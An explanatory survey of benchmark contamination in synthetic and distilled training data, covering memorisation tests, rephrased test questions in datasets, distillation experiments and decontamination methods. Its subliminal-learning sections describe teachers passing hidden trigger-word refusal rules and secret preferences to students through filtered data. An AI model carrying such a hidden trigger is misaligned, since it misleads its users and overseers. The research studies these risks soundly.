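OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one task, which involved the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

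To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. A model judge rated how much new task-specific detail each reply contained. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. When given only a task's identification number and the bare request, Gemini gave details of the bug report and the corrected line of code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

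GPT-5 had access to the reference fix while questioning each model, so it could have revealed the answer. OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. It published one example per model and did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The fixes are also in the projects' public history, so a model could have learned them there rather than from the benchmark, but its score would be inflated either way.

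Evidence from multiple-choice tests is less direct. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one answer option and had the model guess its exact wording. A question usually has many possible wrong options, so an exact guess suggests memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They also guessed some options correctly on the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has memorised the question.

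*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared web searches for leaked MMLU questions with tests of the models' own behaviour. In science and technology subjects, the behavioural tests suggested about 38 percentage points more memorisation than the searches could account for. A web search therefore seems a poor guide to what a closed model was trained on. However, part of the behavioural evidence was a drop in accuracy when questions were reworded, which can also happen when a model has only a shaky understanding of the subject.

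*KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, tested three frontier models for memorisation by giving them the first 35 percent of a question and asking them to continue it. The test found no strong evidence of memorisation, but the models often declined to attempt a faithful continuation, and these refusals do not show whether they remembered the questions.

### Reworded test questions in generated data

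A teacher that has seen a test question may reproduce it when a developer asks for new tasks, probably in different words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched widely used training sets for such rephrased samples. For each test question, they found the most similar training example and had GPT-4 decide whether it was the same question in other words. These are some of the results:

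| Training set | How it was made | Benchmark | Test questions matched | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | Generated by text-davinci-003 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | Rewritten by a model | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
| MathInstruct | Compiled from sources including MATH | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| WizardLM's data | Rewritten by a model | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
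| The Stack (4 GB subset) | Collected from public code | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| Rosetta Code | Collected from a programming wiki | HumanEval | 4 of 164 | 2.4% |
| MATH, training portion | Written by people | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |

Developers used CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples to train several well-known open models, including the first Tülu. One of the examples closely matches a HumanEval problem:

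```
HumanEval
  Request:   sum_to_n is a function that sums numbers from 1 to n.
  Solution:  return sum(range(n + 1))

CodeAlpaca
  Request:   Create a code that summation of all numbers between 1 to n.
  Solution:  res = 0
             for i in range(1, n+1):
                 res += i
             return res
```

The two versions are worded differently, and one solution uses Python's built-in `sum` while the other uses a loop. A search for long runs of shared words would find nothing, even though training a student on the second version also trains it on the task in the first.

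MathInstruct has by far the most matches, but they are weak evidence of what the teacher memorized. The dataset takes material from existing mathematics collections, including MATH, so people may have written many of the matching questions. Just 79 test questions have a match in MATH's own training portion, so it can account for only a small part of the total. The other matches must have come from other collections or from a model, and the audit does not identify which.

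Audits of similar data can produce very different figures. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project to build open chat models, reports that a 110,000-example programming set made with Evol-Instruct overlaps with 70.7 percent of HumanEval, or about 116 problems. Yang and colleagues found 13 matches in a version with 78,300 examples. Both the data and the matching rules differed, so the larger figure does not show a ninefold increase in contamination.

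Matton and colleagues tested how such data affects a model's scores by adding a 110,000-example Evol-Instruct set to the training of Command R, a model from their employer, Cohere. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9 percent and its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, rose by 2 percent. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems the team had commissioned, did not change. One would expect this pattern if the data mostly covered HumanEval's own problems. But LBPP is also harder, and practice on easy exercises may not help with it.

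### phi-1 and its synthetic exercises

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes how Microsoft trained phi-1, a small programming model, and checked its training set for overlap with test questions. GPT-3.5 wrote about 880,000 short Python exercises for the model. The developers varied the exercises mainly by restricting the function names GPT-3.5 could use. Training on these exercises raised phi-1's HumanEval score from 29 to 51 percent.

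The developers first searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both an exercise and a HumanEval problem. They found matches for four problems, all false alarms. In one case, both texts explained that the frequency of an integer is the number of times it appears in the list.

They then compared the programs themselves. One measure used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find programs that did similar things. The other compared syntax trees, which represent the structure of code and ignore names and comments. At a strict threshold of 95 percent structural similarity, 71 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises.

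Some matches were hard to spot. One HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and the matching exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line. Both solutions sort the list, go through neighbouring pairs and keep the pair with the smallest difference.

To find out how much the matches had helped, the developers removed them and retrained the model. They also tested StarCoder, a model 12 times as large that had not been trained on these exercises.

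| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without a close match | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Phi-1 scored 81.7 percent on the matched problems and 26.9 percent on the others. This gap isn't clear evidence of memorisation, because StarCoder also scored about twice as high on the matched problems. These problems are probably easier, or more typical of the exercises that programmers practise on. After retraining without the matches, phi-1 solved five fewer of the 71 matched problems and five more of the others, so its total stayed the same.

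The developers concluded that contamination did not explain phi-1's results, and a stricter test partly supports them. When they lowered the threshold to 80 percent similarity, which removed 354,000 exercises, the retrained model's score fell from 50.6 to 45.1 percent, still ahead of StarCoder. They did not train a comparison model with the same number of exercises removed at random, so the drop could be due to losing the matches or to having 40 percent less data.

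Phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from the 71 matched problems, and it was slightly behind on the rest. The exercises seem to have taught it to solve the kind of problem that HumanEval contains. GPT-3.5 could have written such exercises because it had memorized HumanEval, or because short Python exercises tend to be alike.

Developers of synthetic data still rely on word-for-word checks. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) had models rewrite web pages and searched the results for runs of ten words from its benchmarks. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057 percent) contained one. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which generated whole textbooks, searched for runs of 13 words and acknowledges that this cannot rule out paraphrased test questions. Such a search would have missed nearly all of phi-1's disguised matches.

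### Test questions in the prompts

Test questions can enter the generated data through the teacher's prompts, even if the teacher has not memorized them. Conversations from chat services can contain many benchmark questions. According to *Tulu 3*, LMSYS-Chat-1M overlaps with 10.3 percent of MMLU (roughly 1,400 questions) and 17.7 percent of HumanEval (about 29 problems), likely because people used familiar test questions to compare models on LMSYS's site. *Tulu 3* warns that ShareGPT and WildChat probably have the same problem.

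Dataset makers can also use benchmark questions as prompts. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on the earlier Tülu 2 models, reports that UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers rated by GPT-4, contained prompts from TruthfulQA. The Tülu team noticed the overlap only after using UltraFeedback in training. They also could not rule out that the GPT models they used for comparison had been trained on the benchmarks.

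Test questions can also get into generated data through seed examples, where they are harder to notice. To make the dataset for StarCoder2-Instruct, for example, developers took pieces of code from GitHub and had a model turn each one into a programming problem with a solution and tests. GitHub holds dozens of copies of every HumanEval problem. If one of those copies becomes a seed, the model may turn it back into something close to the original question, even if it was never trained on HumanEval.

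Prompts are the easiest route to check for test questions, because the developer has the prompts and can search the seeds and user requests before the teacher answers them. This search misses any question that the teacher has memorized but that isn't in the prompts.

### Memory or coincidence

Matches in generated data do not show that the teacher memorized the test. Adding the numbers from 1 to n is one of the first exercises in many programming courses, so text-davinci-003 could have produced it without having been trained on HumanEval. Matton and colleagues point out that the number of short, self-contained programming problems is limited, and a dataset of 100,000 examples may include most of them.

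Human-written datasets also overlap with the benchmarks. The audit matched 18.9 percent of HumanEval to its subset of The Stack, a higher share than for CodeAlpaca. This is a poor measure of how much overlap occurs by chance, because The Stack comes from public code and probably includes copies of HumanEval. MATH's training portion is a better measure because it was kept separate from the test portion, yet the overlap is still 1.6 percent. For example, one training problem is to count the positive three-digit numbers divisible by 11, and one test problem is to count those that are multiples of 11. Even 1.6 percent may overstate chance overlap, since both portions consist of competition problems.

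Rosetta Code, a wiki where programmers solve the same tasks in many languages, is a rough comparison for CodeAlpaca. Its 4,260 examples matched four HumanEval problems, and CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples matched 21, so both had about one matched problem per thousand examples. Four matches are too few for a firm conclusion, but CodeAlpaca's rate is not obviously higher than a collection of ordinary programming tasks would produce.

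In commercial software, many matches with benchmark solutions can be accidental. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, searched 404,720 files for runs of 13 tokens from benchmark solutions and removed 907. A single common way of splitting a list accounted for 380 of those.

In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) try to allow for this when they look for contamination in programming data, including CodeAlpaca. They distinguish tasks that are functionally identical, tasks that differ only in small details, and tasks that share only a method. They then exclude trivial tasks, because these recur in tutorials and textbooks and would exaggerate the contamination. Their examples of trivial operations include computing sums, so they would probably exclude the sum-from-1-to-n pair and not count it as a sign of a leak, though a student could still benefit from training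 on that task.

Arbitrary details are much better evidence of memory, because a model wouldn't reproduce them by chance. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from an open base model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After solving one HumanEval problem, the model wrote the next four in the benchmark's order, with the reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble". Across all its runs, it wrote out 96 percent of HumanEval's problems with their exact solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9 percent.

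Even an exact match does not always show that a model memorised a test. All four models in that study appeared to reproduce between 12 and 15 percent of WinoGrande, a test of pronoun meaning, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model given one can easily produce the other. In another example from the study, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to harmonise a tune for four voices. When asked to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests used, although the instructions did not mention them. This suggests memorisation, but choral ranges are fairly standard, so it is weaker evidence than the misspelling.

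Reworded questions seldom preserve such details, so researchers would need a comparison. They could count how often the data a teacher writes matches a benchmark that could have been in the teacher's training data, and how often it matches an equally difficult benchmark written after the teacher's training ended. If the teacher is reproducing memorized questions, the older benchmark should have more matches. Matton and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that two synthetic programming sets resembled LBPP less than they resembled HumanEval or MBPP. But they had asked the people writing LBPP for original and difficult problems, which would lower the similarity whether or not the teacher had memorized anything.

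Another option is to give the same seeds and prompts to a second teacher of similar ability whose training data verifiably excludes the benchmark. The second teacher can't be a closed model, because outsiders can't check its training data. If both teachers produced about the same number of matches with the benchmark, coincidence or the prompts would be enough to explain them.

Researchers can also test the original teacher directly, for example by giving it half of a test question to complete. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may complete a question it has never seen, and that one trained on reworded versions may fail to complete the original. Balloccu and colleagues note that some closed models have filters that stop them from repeating training text. Researchers can no longer test CodeAlpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, because OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024.

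## Benchmark gains passed on without any test question in the data

A student model's benchmark score can reflect its teacher's exposure to the test even when the distillation data contains no test question in any wording. Researchers have demonstrated this by training teachers on test data and then distilling them on other material. The effect can be very large when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. It is smaller when the student learns only from the teacher's text, and the evidence for it is much weaker. None of the experiments paired a closed commercial teacher that had seen a benchmark with an unrelated open student.

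### How a test can affect unrelated answers

Training a teacher model on a benchmark changes weights that it also uses for other requests, so its output probabilities shift slightly on those requests too. A student trained to reproduce those probabilities, or text sampled from them, may take on part of the change that raised the teacher's score.

That change can have several parts. The teacher may have memorised answers, learned some science from the questions, or learned to reply with a single letter when given four options. Small models often handle that format badly, so practice with it can raise their scores. A student that inherits any of these will do better on the test, but only the memorised answers make its score a misleading measure of its knowledge.

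### Rankings from a contaminated teacher

*Training on the Test Model* (Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney, 2024) studies models that rank documents for a search engine. Such a model reads a query and a document and scores how relevant the document is to the query. The search engine then sorts the documents by score. Researchers test these models on queries for which people have already graded documents by relevance.

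The researchers trained pairs of teachers from ELECTRA, a small language model from 2020, on web passages and search queries from Microsoft's Bing. The only difference within a pair was that the contaminated teacher also trained on the human grades from a test collection, which made up less than 0.1 percent of its training examples. Students then learned from one teacher or the other without seeing the test data themselves.

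Some students learned from the teacher's scores, while others used a method called RankNet to learn only from the teacher's ranking of the documents. Developers often distil closed models this way because they can ask such a model to sort a list even when they cannot see its scores.

The main measure was nDCG@10, which rewards a model for putting the most relevant documents near the top of its first ten results:

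```
DCG@10  = Σ_{i=1..10} rel_i / log2(i + 1)
nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible order)
```

Here rel_i is the human grade of the document in position i. Suppose a query has one relevant document, with a grade of 1. A model that puts it first scores 1, a model that puts it third scores 1 / log2(4) = 0.5, and a model that puts it eleventh scores 0.

The three test collections come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. TREC COVID has medical queries about the pandemic, and the two Deep Learning collections have general web queries. Each cell of this table gives the score for the clean teacher or its student first, then the score for the contaminated teacher or its student.

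| Model | TREC COVID | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.590 → 0.746 | 0.701 → 0.740 | 0.700 → 0.688 |
| Student, from differences between scores | 0.610 → 0.690 | 0.712 → 0.728 | 0.719 → 0.719 |
| Student, from the distribution of scores | 0.606 → 0.657 | 0.704 → 0.707 | 0.704 → 0.713 |
| Student, from the order alone | 0.604 → 0.718 | 0.698 → 0.715 | 0.705 → 0.686 |

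On TREC COVID, the student trained only on the teacher's ordering, without its scores, gained the most. Its gain of 0.114 was nearly three quarters of the teacher's, so withholding the scores gave no protection against contamination. On Deep Learning 2020, the teacher did slightly worse after training on the test, so it had no gain to pass on.

Some of these gains probably reflect better ranking in general, because carefully graded documents are good training data whichever test they come from. When Kalal and colleagues contaminated a teacher with TREC COVID, its student's score on Deep Learning 2019 rose from 0.704 to 0.717. This was a larger gain than when the teacher was contaminated with Deep Learning 2019 itself.

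This does not explain much of the TREC COVID result. In the same comparison, contamination with either of the other collections raised the TREC COVID score by at most 0.017, while contamination with TREC COVID raised it by 0.051. The teacher may have passed on memorized grades or better knowledge of pandemic medicine, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

The students do not appear to have become better search models overall. On TREC COVID, mean average precision, a second measure that also counts results below the top ten, fell from 0.163 to 0.091 for the student trained on the contaminated teacher's ordering. Kalal and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be the cause.

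BERT students of the contaminated ELECTRA teachers scored between 0.672 and 0.685 on TREC COVID, well above the clean teacher's 0.590. But the published results include no BERT student of a clean teacher, so they do not show how much the contamination contributed to these scores.

### GPQA answers passed on through medical questions

*Data Laundering* tested an extreme case by training a two-layer BERT, tiny by modern standards, on GPQA Diamond's questions and answers until the model scored 95 percent. This model then served as the teacher for a fresh two-layer BERT, which learned from its logits on 20,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

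The student, a two-layer BERT, scored 73.94 percent on GPQA Diamond, close to the 77.3 percent OpenAI had reported for o1. After ordinary training on MedMCQA, the same model scored 25.76 percent, which is chance level. A model that small cannot solve graduate-level physics problems, so the gain almost certainly came from what the teacher had learned from the test.

The effect persisted when the teacher's influence was reduced. The student still scored 48.48 percent with the mixing ratio α at 0.1, which gave the medical questions' correct answers nine tenths of the weight in the loss. With only 500 medical questions, it scored 48.99 percent. When the researchers made each student the teacher of the next, the fifth student scored 72.22 percent.

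MedMCQA is not completely unrelated to GPQA, which includes biology. The researchers found 47 pairs of questions from the two sets with a fairly similar meaning, so they also tried replacing the medical text with nonsense:

| Text of the distillation questions | Student's GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Original medical questions and options | 74.75% |
| Original questions, options of random characters | 56.57% |
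| Questions and options of random characters | 48.99% |
| The letter "a" repeated throughout | 28.65% |

Random characters contain no biology, but they still produced about half of the gain because they vary. The teacher outputs slightly different probabilities for each random string, and each set of probabilities gives the student some information about the teacher's weights. When every question is the same row of a's, the teacher gives the same response every time, and the student learns almost nothing from it.

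The experiment has limited implications for closed models because every student learned from logits and came from the same model family as its teacher. The effect also looked weaker in newer models. A Llama 3.2 student with one billion parameters scored only 35.85 percent on the test, although its teacher had scored 100 percent. *Data Laundering* does not report how the Llama students would have scored without a contaminated teacher, so part of that score may reflect the student's own ability.

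### Number sequences and the clean-teacher control

In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues ran a similar experiment that used larger models and included text distillation. Their teachers were Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and a model from Google's Gemma family. They trained each teacher to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and shuffled the options again before testing so that memorising an answer's position would not help.

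Only the GPQA experiment tests for inherited contamination. Its teachers trained on the 448-question main set, which contains all 198 Diamond questions used in the test. For ARC-Challenge, the teachers trained only on the benchmark's 1,119 training questions, so any gain there comes from inherited knowledge of the task.

The students learned from 3,000 examples. The prompts asked the teacher either to continue a list of numbers such as "762, 352, 147, 287" or to answer general questions from Dolly, a public set of human-written instructions. For each kind of prompt, one student trained on the teacher's text and another on its logits. None of the examples contained a question, option or answer from the benchmarks.

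All four students that trained on number sequences as text improved on GPQA, by 3.17 percentage points on average. Those that trained on Dolly answers as text improved by 4.81 points. But any extra training can change a score, so the researchers also ran a control in which the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, learned from a clean teacher, the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B without the benchmark training.

| Test and channel | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher | Difference between teachers |
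|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers, text | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 1.52 |
| GPQA, numbers, logits | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.29 | 1.01 |
| GPQA, Dolly, text | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 | 5.05 |
| GPQA, Dolly, logits | 26.26 | 25.76 | 29.80 | 4.04 |
| ARC, numbers, text | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 | 8.87 |
| ARC, numbers, logits | 50.00 | 51.96 | 55.46 | 3.50 |
| ARC, Dolly, text | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 | 8.02 |
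| ARC, Dolly, logits | 50.00 | 48.98 | 56.66 | 7.68 |

In the first row, the student gained 3.54 points from the benchmark-trained teacher and 2.02 points from the clean teacher, which is the control. Only the 1.52-point difference could come from the teacher's benchmark training. Of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the student answered 52 correctly before distillation, 56 after learning from the clean teacher and 59 after learning from the benchmark-trained one. The difference between the two teachers is therefore three questions in a single training run.

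A difference of three questions could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about nine questions if the two students' correct answers were independent. The difference with Dolly text is ten questions, which is still only about one standard error. Random guessing would give 49 or 50 correct answers, so the student was close to guessing before it learned from either teacher. The benchmark-trained teacher came out ahead in all four GPQA channels, but these share a teacher and a set of test questions, so the four results are not independent.

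The ARC result is more reliable. The 8.87-point gain from number sequences equals 104 of ARC's 1,172 test questions, with a standard error of about 24 questions. The choice of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although a single run does not show how much the score would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

This gain is not contamination, but it may not reflect better knowledge of science either. The clean teacher had no extra practice with multiple-choice questions, so the control does not separate knowledge of ARC from the habit of answering with a letter. A teacher trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions would be a better comparison. For GPQA, the 250 main-set questions outside Diamond could serve the same purpose.

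The Gemma students' scores on ARC hardly changed, with differences between −0.94 and +0.77 points. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the students had little room to improve. This explanation fits the larger student, which started at 89.42 percent, slightly above its teacher. The smaller student did not clearly improve either, although it started at 77.82 percent, below its teacher's 88.57 percent.

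### Subliminal learning

Training on number sequences comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers, and train a student on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

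Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. On some prompt, a small Δ changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by:

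```
step     = η · Jᵀ J Δ
step · Δ = η · ‖J Δ‖²  ≥  0
```

Here η is the learning rate. The second line can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ came from training on a benchmark, the student moves at least slightly towards weights that score well on that benchmark. This could explain why random characters worked in *Data Laundering*, if the teacher and student started from the same pretrained BERT.

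The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the teacher's J and the student's J then differ and the product can be positive or negative. It also covers only small changes and does not predict how far the student will move. A student trained on text gets a much noisier version of the same signal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

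The effect is more reliable in some models than in others. Using the original method, *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested.

### What carries the trait

In early explanations, particular tokens carried the signal. One proposal was that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, which then appear more often in the teacher's lists. But other researchers found that the transfer persisted when they trained only on numbers without such a link.

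Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher's internal activations. Such a shift can be used as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost no sign of the trait. Adding the vector to a model without the instruction made that model's numbers pass on the trait.

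In their account, the vector also affects which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal structure can best imitate those numbers by adopting the vector, which also gives it the love of cats. This also explains why the effect is weak between different models, whose internal structures differ. In one test, Blank and colleagues took a trait's vector from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and applied it while OLMo predicted number lists that Qwen had written under the same trait. The vector made OLMo's predictions worse.

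Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The "rank" sets the size of the addition. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the smallest additions transferred the trait most strongly.

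Feng and colleagues also showed that transfer depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced strong transfer. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

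These findings make the GPQA result with number sequences harder to believe. Mansurov and colleagues trained all of their students' weights, used only 3,000 sequences, and in the clean-teacher comparison used a teacher and student of different sizes. Research on subliminal learning would predict little or no transfer under those conditions. Benchmark knowledge might transfer more easily than a preference for cats, but a difference of three questions could just as well be chance. The ARC gain from number sequences needs another explanation, and repeated runs would show whether it is real.

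### From preferences to skills

A benchmark score reflects a skill more than a preference. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) tested whether skills can spread in the same way. They trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 97.6 percent. The model then answered 11,000 of Alpaca's instructions, and the researchers removed everything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained on the remaining text, reached 44.1 percent.

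A control student trained on a clean teacher's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 percent. The gain of 17.5 points is an average over three runs on 3,300 questions, which makes it much stronger evidence than the GPQA result. It shows that ordinary text can pass on a measurable skill without containing any examples of it. With LoRA training limited to some of the model's layers, the student reached 59.8 percent.

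A harder task gave a more mixed result. The teacher learned to predict the four whole numbers that a small, randomly generated neural network would output, a function that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words learned part of the function, while one trained on the teacher's text learned none of it. The second student still gave four whole numbers in every answer, which the untrained model did only 0.1 percent of the time. The teacher's text did include lists of words separated by commas, so this student had seen a similar format. Even so, format seems to transfer more easily than skill, and the same may be true of the single-letter answers in the ARC experiment.

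Dubiński and colleagues also tried the letter-counting experiment with a student from a different developer, Nvidia's Nemotron. It scored 9.5 percent after training on the Qwen teacher's text and 9.3 percent in the clean-teacher control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 percent, but it did not learn it from the Qwen teacher's unrelated answers.

### A closed teacher and an unrelated student

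Most cases of distilling a commercial model resemble the Nemotron experiment more than the others. The developer gets text without logits, and the student's base model comes from another company. This table shows which combinations researchers have tested.

| Study | Teacher and student | What the student saw | What the teacher had learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Laundering* | Same family (BERT, GPT-2, Llama) | Logits | The test itself | Up to 48 points gained |
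| Kalal and colleagues | Both ELECTRA | Scores or order | The test itself | Large gain on one test of three |
| Kalal and colleagues | ELECTRA to BERT | Scores or order | The test itself | High score on one test, no clean comparison |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Qwen, different sizes | Text | GPQA test questions | 1.5 to 5 points above the control, within chance |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Same Qwen model | Text | Letter counting | 17.5 points above the control |
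| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen to Nemotron | Text | Letter counting | No gain |
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4.1 to Qwen | Text | A preference for owls | No transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo, both directions | Text | A preference for an animal | Weak transfer |

The experiments do not cover the case that matters most here, in which a teacher that has trained on a benchmark generates text on unrelated subjects for another developer's student. The two closest experiments, one with Nemotron and one with GPT-4.1, found no effect.

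Tang and colleagues show that a teacher's preference for an animal can pass to a student even when the two don't share a base model. They used small open models, including the Pythia series, and counted a run as a success only if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of runs succeeded, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14 percent succeeded, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had begun to decline.

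Training a student without access to the teacher's logits also reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Mansurov and colleagues gave teachers a hidden rule to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. Students that learned from the logits of the teacher's Dolly answers refused 57.5 percent of triggered requests on average, compared with 1.1 percent for students that learned from the text. Dubiński and colleagues did pass on a hidden rule through text, but their student shared the teacher's base model and needed about 3.4 million number sequences before it first followed the rule.

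The teachers in these experiments were also trained directly on the test questions shortly before they were used as teachers, which is far more intensive exposure than a commercial model is likely to have had. In a commercial model, a leaked benchmark is usually a tiny part of the pretraining data, and much more training follows. A hundred copies of HumanEval, at 300 tokens per problem, would make up about 0.00005 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The share in the ranking experiment was described only as below 0.1 percent, a limit 2,000 times as high. A model can still memorise a benchmark from a share as small as HumanEval's would be, as ERNIE's recitation of it suggests, but nobody has measured how much this changes the model's answers to unrelated requests.

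The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, however, involved thousands of times more exchanges than the 3,000 examples in the GPQA experiment. If more data strengthens transfer between unrelated models, as it does between copies of the same model, small experiments could miss an effect that appears at commercial scale.

Ordinary prose may also carry a teacher's traits to students from other model families, which number lists do not. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher with a secret preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers Alpaca's instructions. Students from other families acquired the preference even after filters had removed every mention of the country. Later work found faint hints in the text that human readers and model judges could often spot. A different model can learn from these hints because they have meaning. Similarly, a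 commercial teacher trained on a benchmark could favour facts and methods that the test rewards, and an unrelated student could learn these from the text.

Hidden transfer was strongest under conditions that are more common inside companies. A company that distils its own large model into a cheaper one has the logits and as much data as it wants, and the two models may share a base. If the large model had trained on test questions, the small one could gain some of the benefit, and outsiders could not check by repeating the training with a clean teacher.

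## Finding and removing contamination in a dataset or a model

Developers can search their training data for benchmark questions and delete the matches, a step known as decontamination. These searches usually catch exact copies but often miss rewordings, and they cannot find what a teacher model passes on through unrelated text. Anyone who can query a finished model can also test it for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. These tests don't require the training data, but they seldom prove how a model got its score, and they work worst on closed models.

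### Matching runs of words

The usual method is a simple, fast search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A program lists every run of, say, ten words in the benchmark and removes any training text that contains one of them. Many developers have used runs of 8 to 13 words.

Yang and colleagues show how it fails, using a GSM8K question about a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Here are some phrases from the question and from a rephrased version:

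| Test question | Rephrased sample |
|---|---|
| lay 16 eggs per day | produce 16 eggs each day |
| eats three for breakfast every morning | consumes three of them for her morning meal |
| for $2 per fresh duck egg | for $2 per egg |

The test question has 52 words and therefore 43 runs of ten words. The rephrased version contains none of these runs, though its numbers and answer are the same. The longest runs the two versions share have four words, such as "muffins for her friends", so even a search for five-word runs would find nothing.

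Shorter runs also produce more false matches. Many MMLU questions ask whether two statements are true and offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". That list is 12 words long, counting the option letters, so a ten-word search matches questions that have nothing else in common. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a set of small models for devices such as robots, reports a search for five-word runs that gives more weight to rare phrases and takes into account the overlap in the answers.

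### Embeddings and a model as judge

A search can also compare meanings, using the angle between two texts' embeddings, treated as vectors u and v:

```
similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)
```

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The developer picks a threshold and treats every training example that scores above it as a match.

It is hard to find a similarity threshold that works everywhere. In MMLU, Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 would suit abstract algebra, where even unrelated questions resemble one another, but would miss rephrased sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra.

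They audited CodeAlpaca and other datasets with their own method, the LLM decontaminator. It uses embeddings to shortlist the k training examples most similar to each test question, then has a strong model such as GPT-4 judge whether each one is a rephrasing of the question. With k = 1, checking HumanEval against CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples takes 164 requests to the judge, compared with about 3.3 million for every pair.

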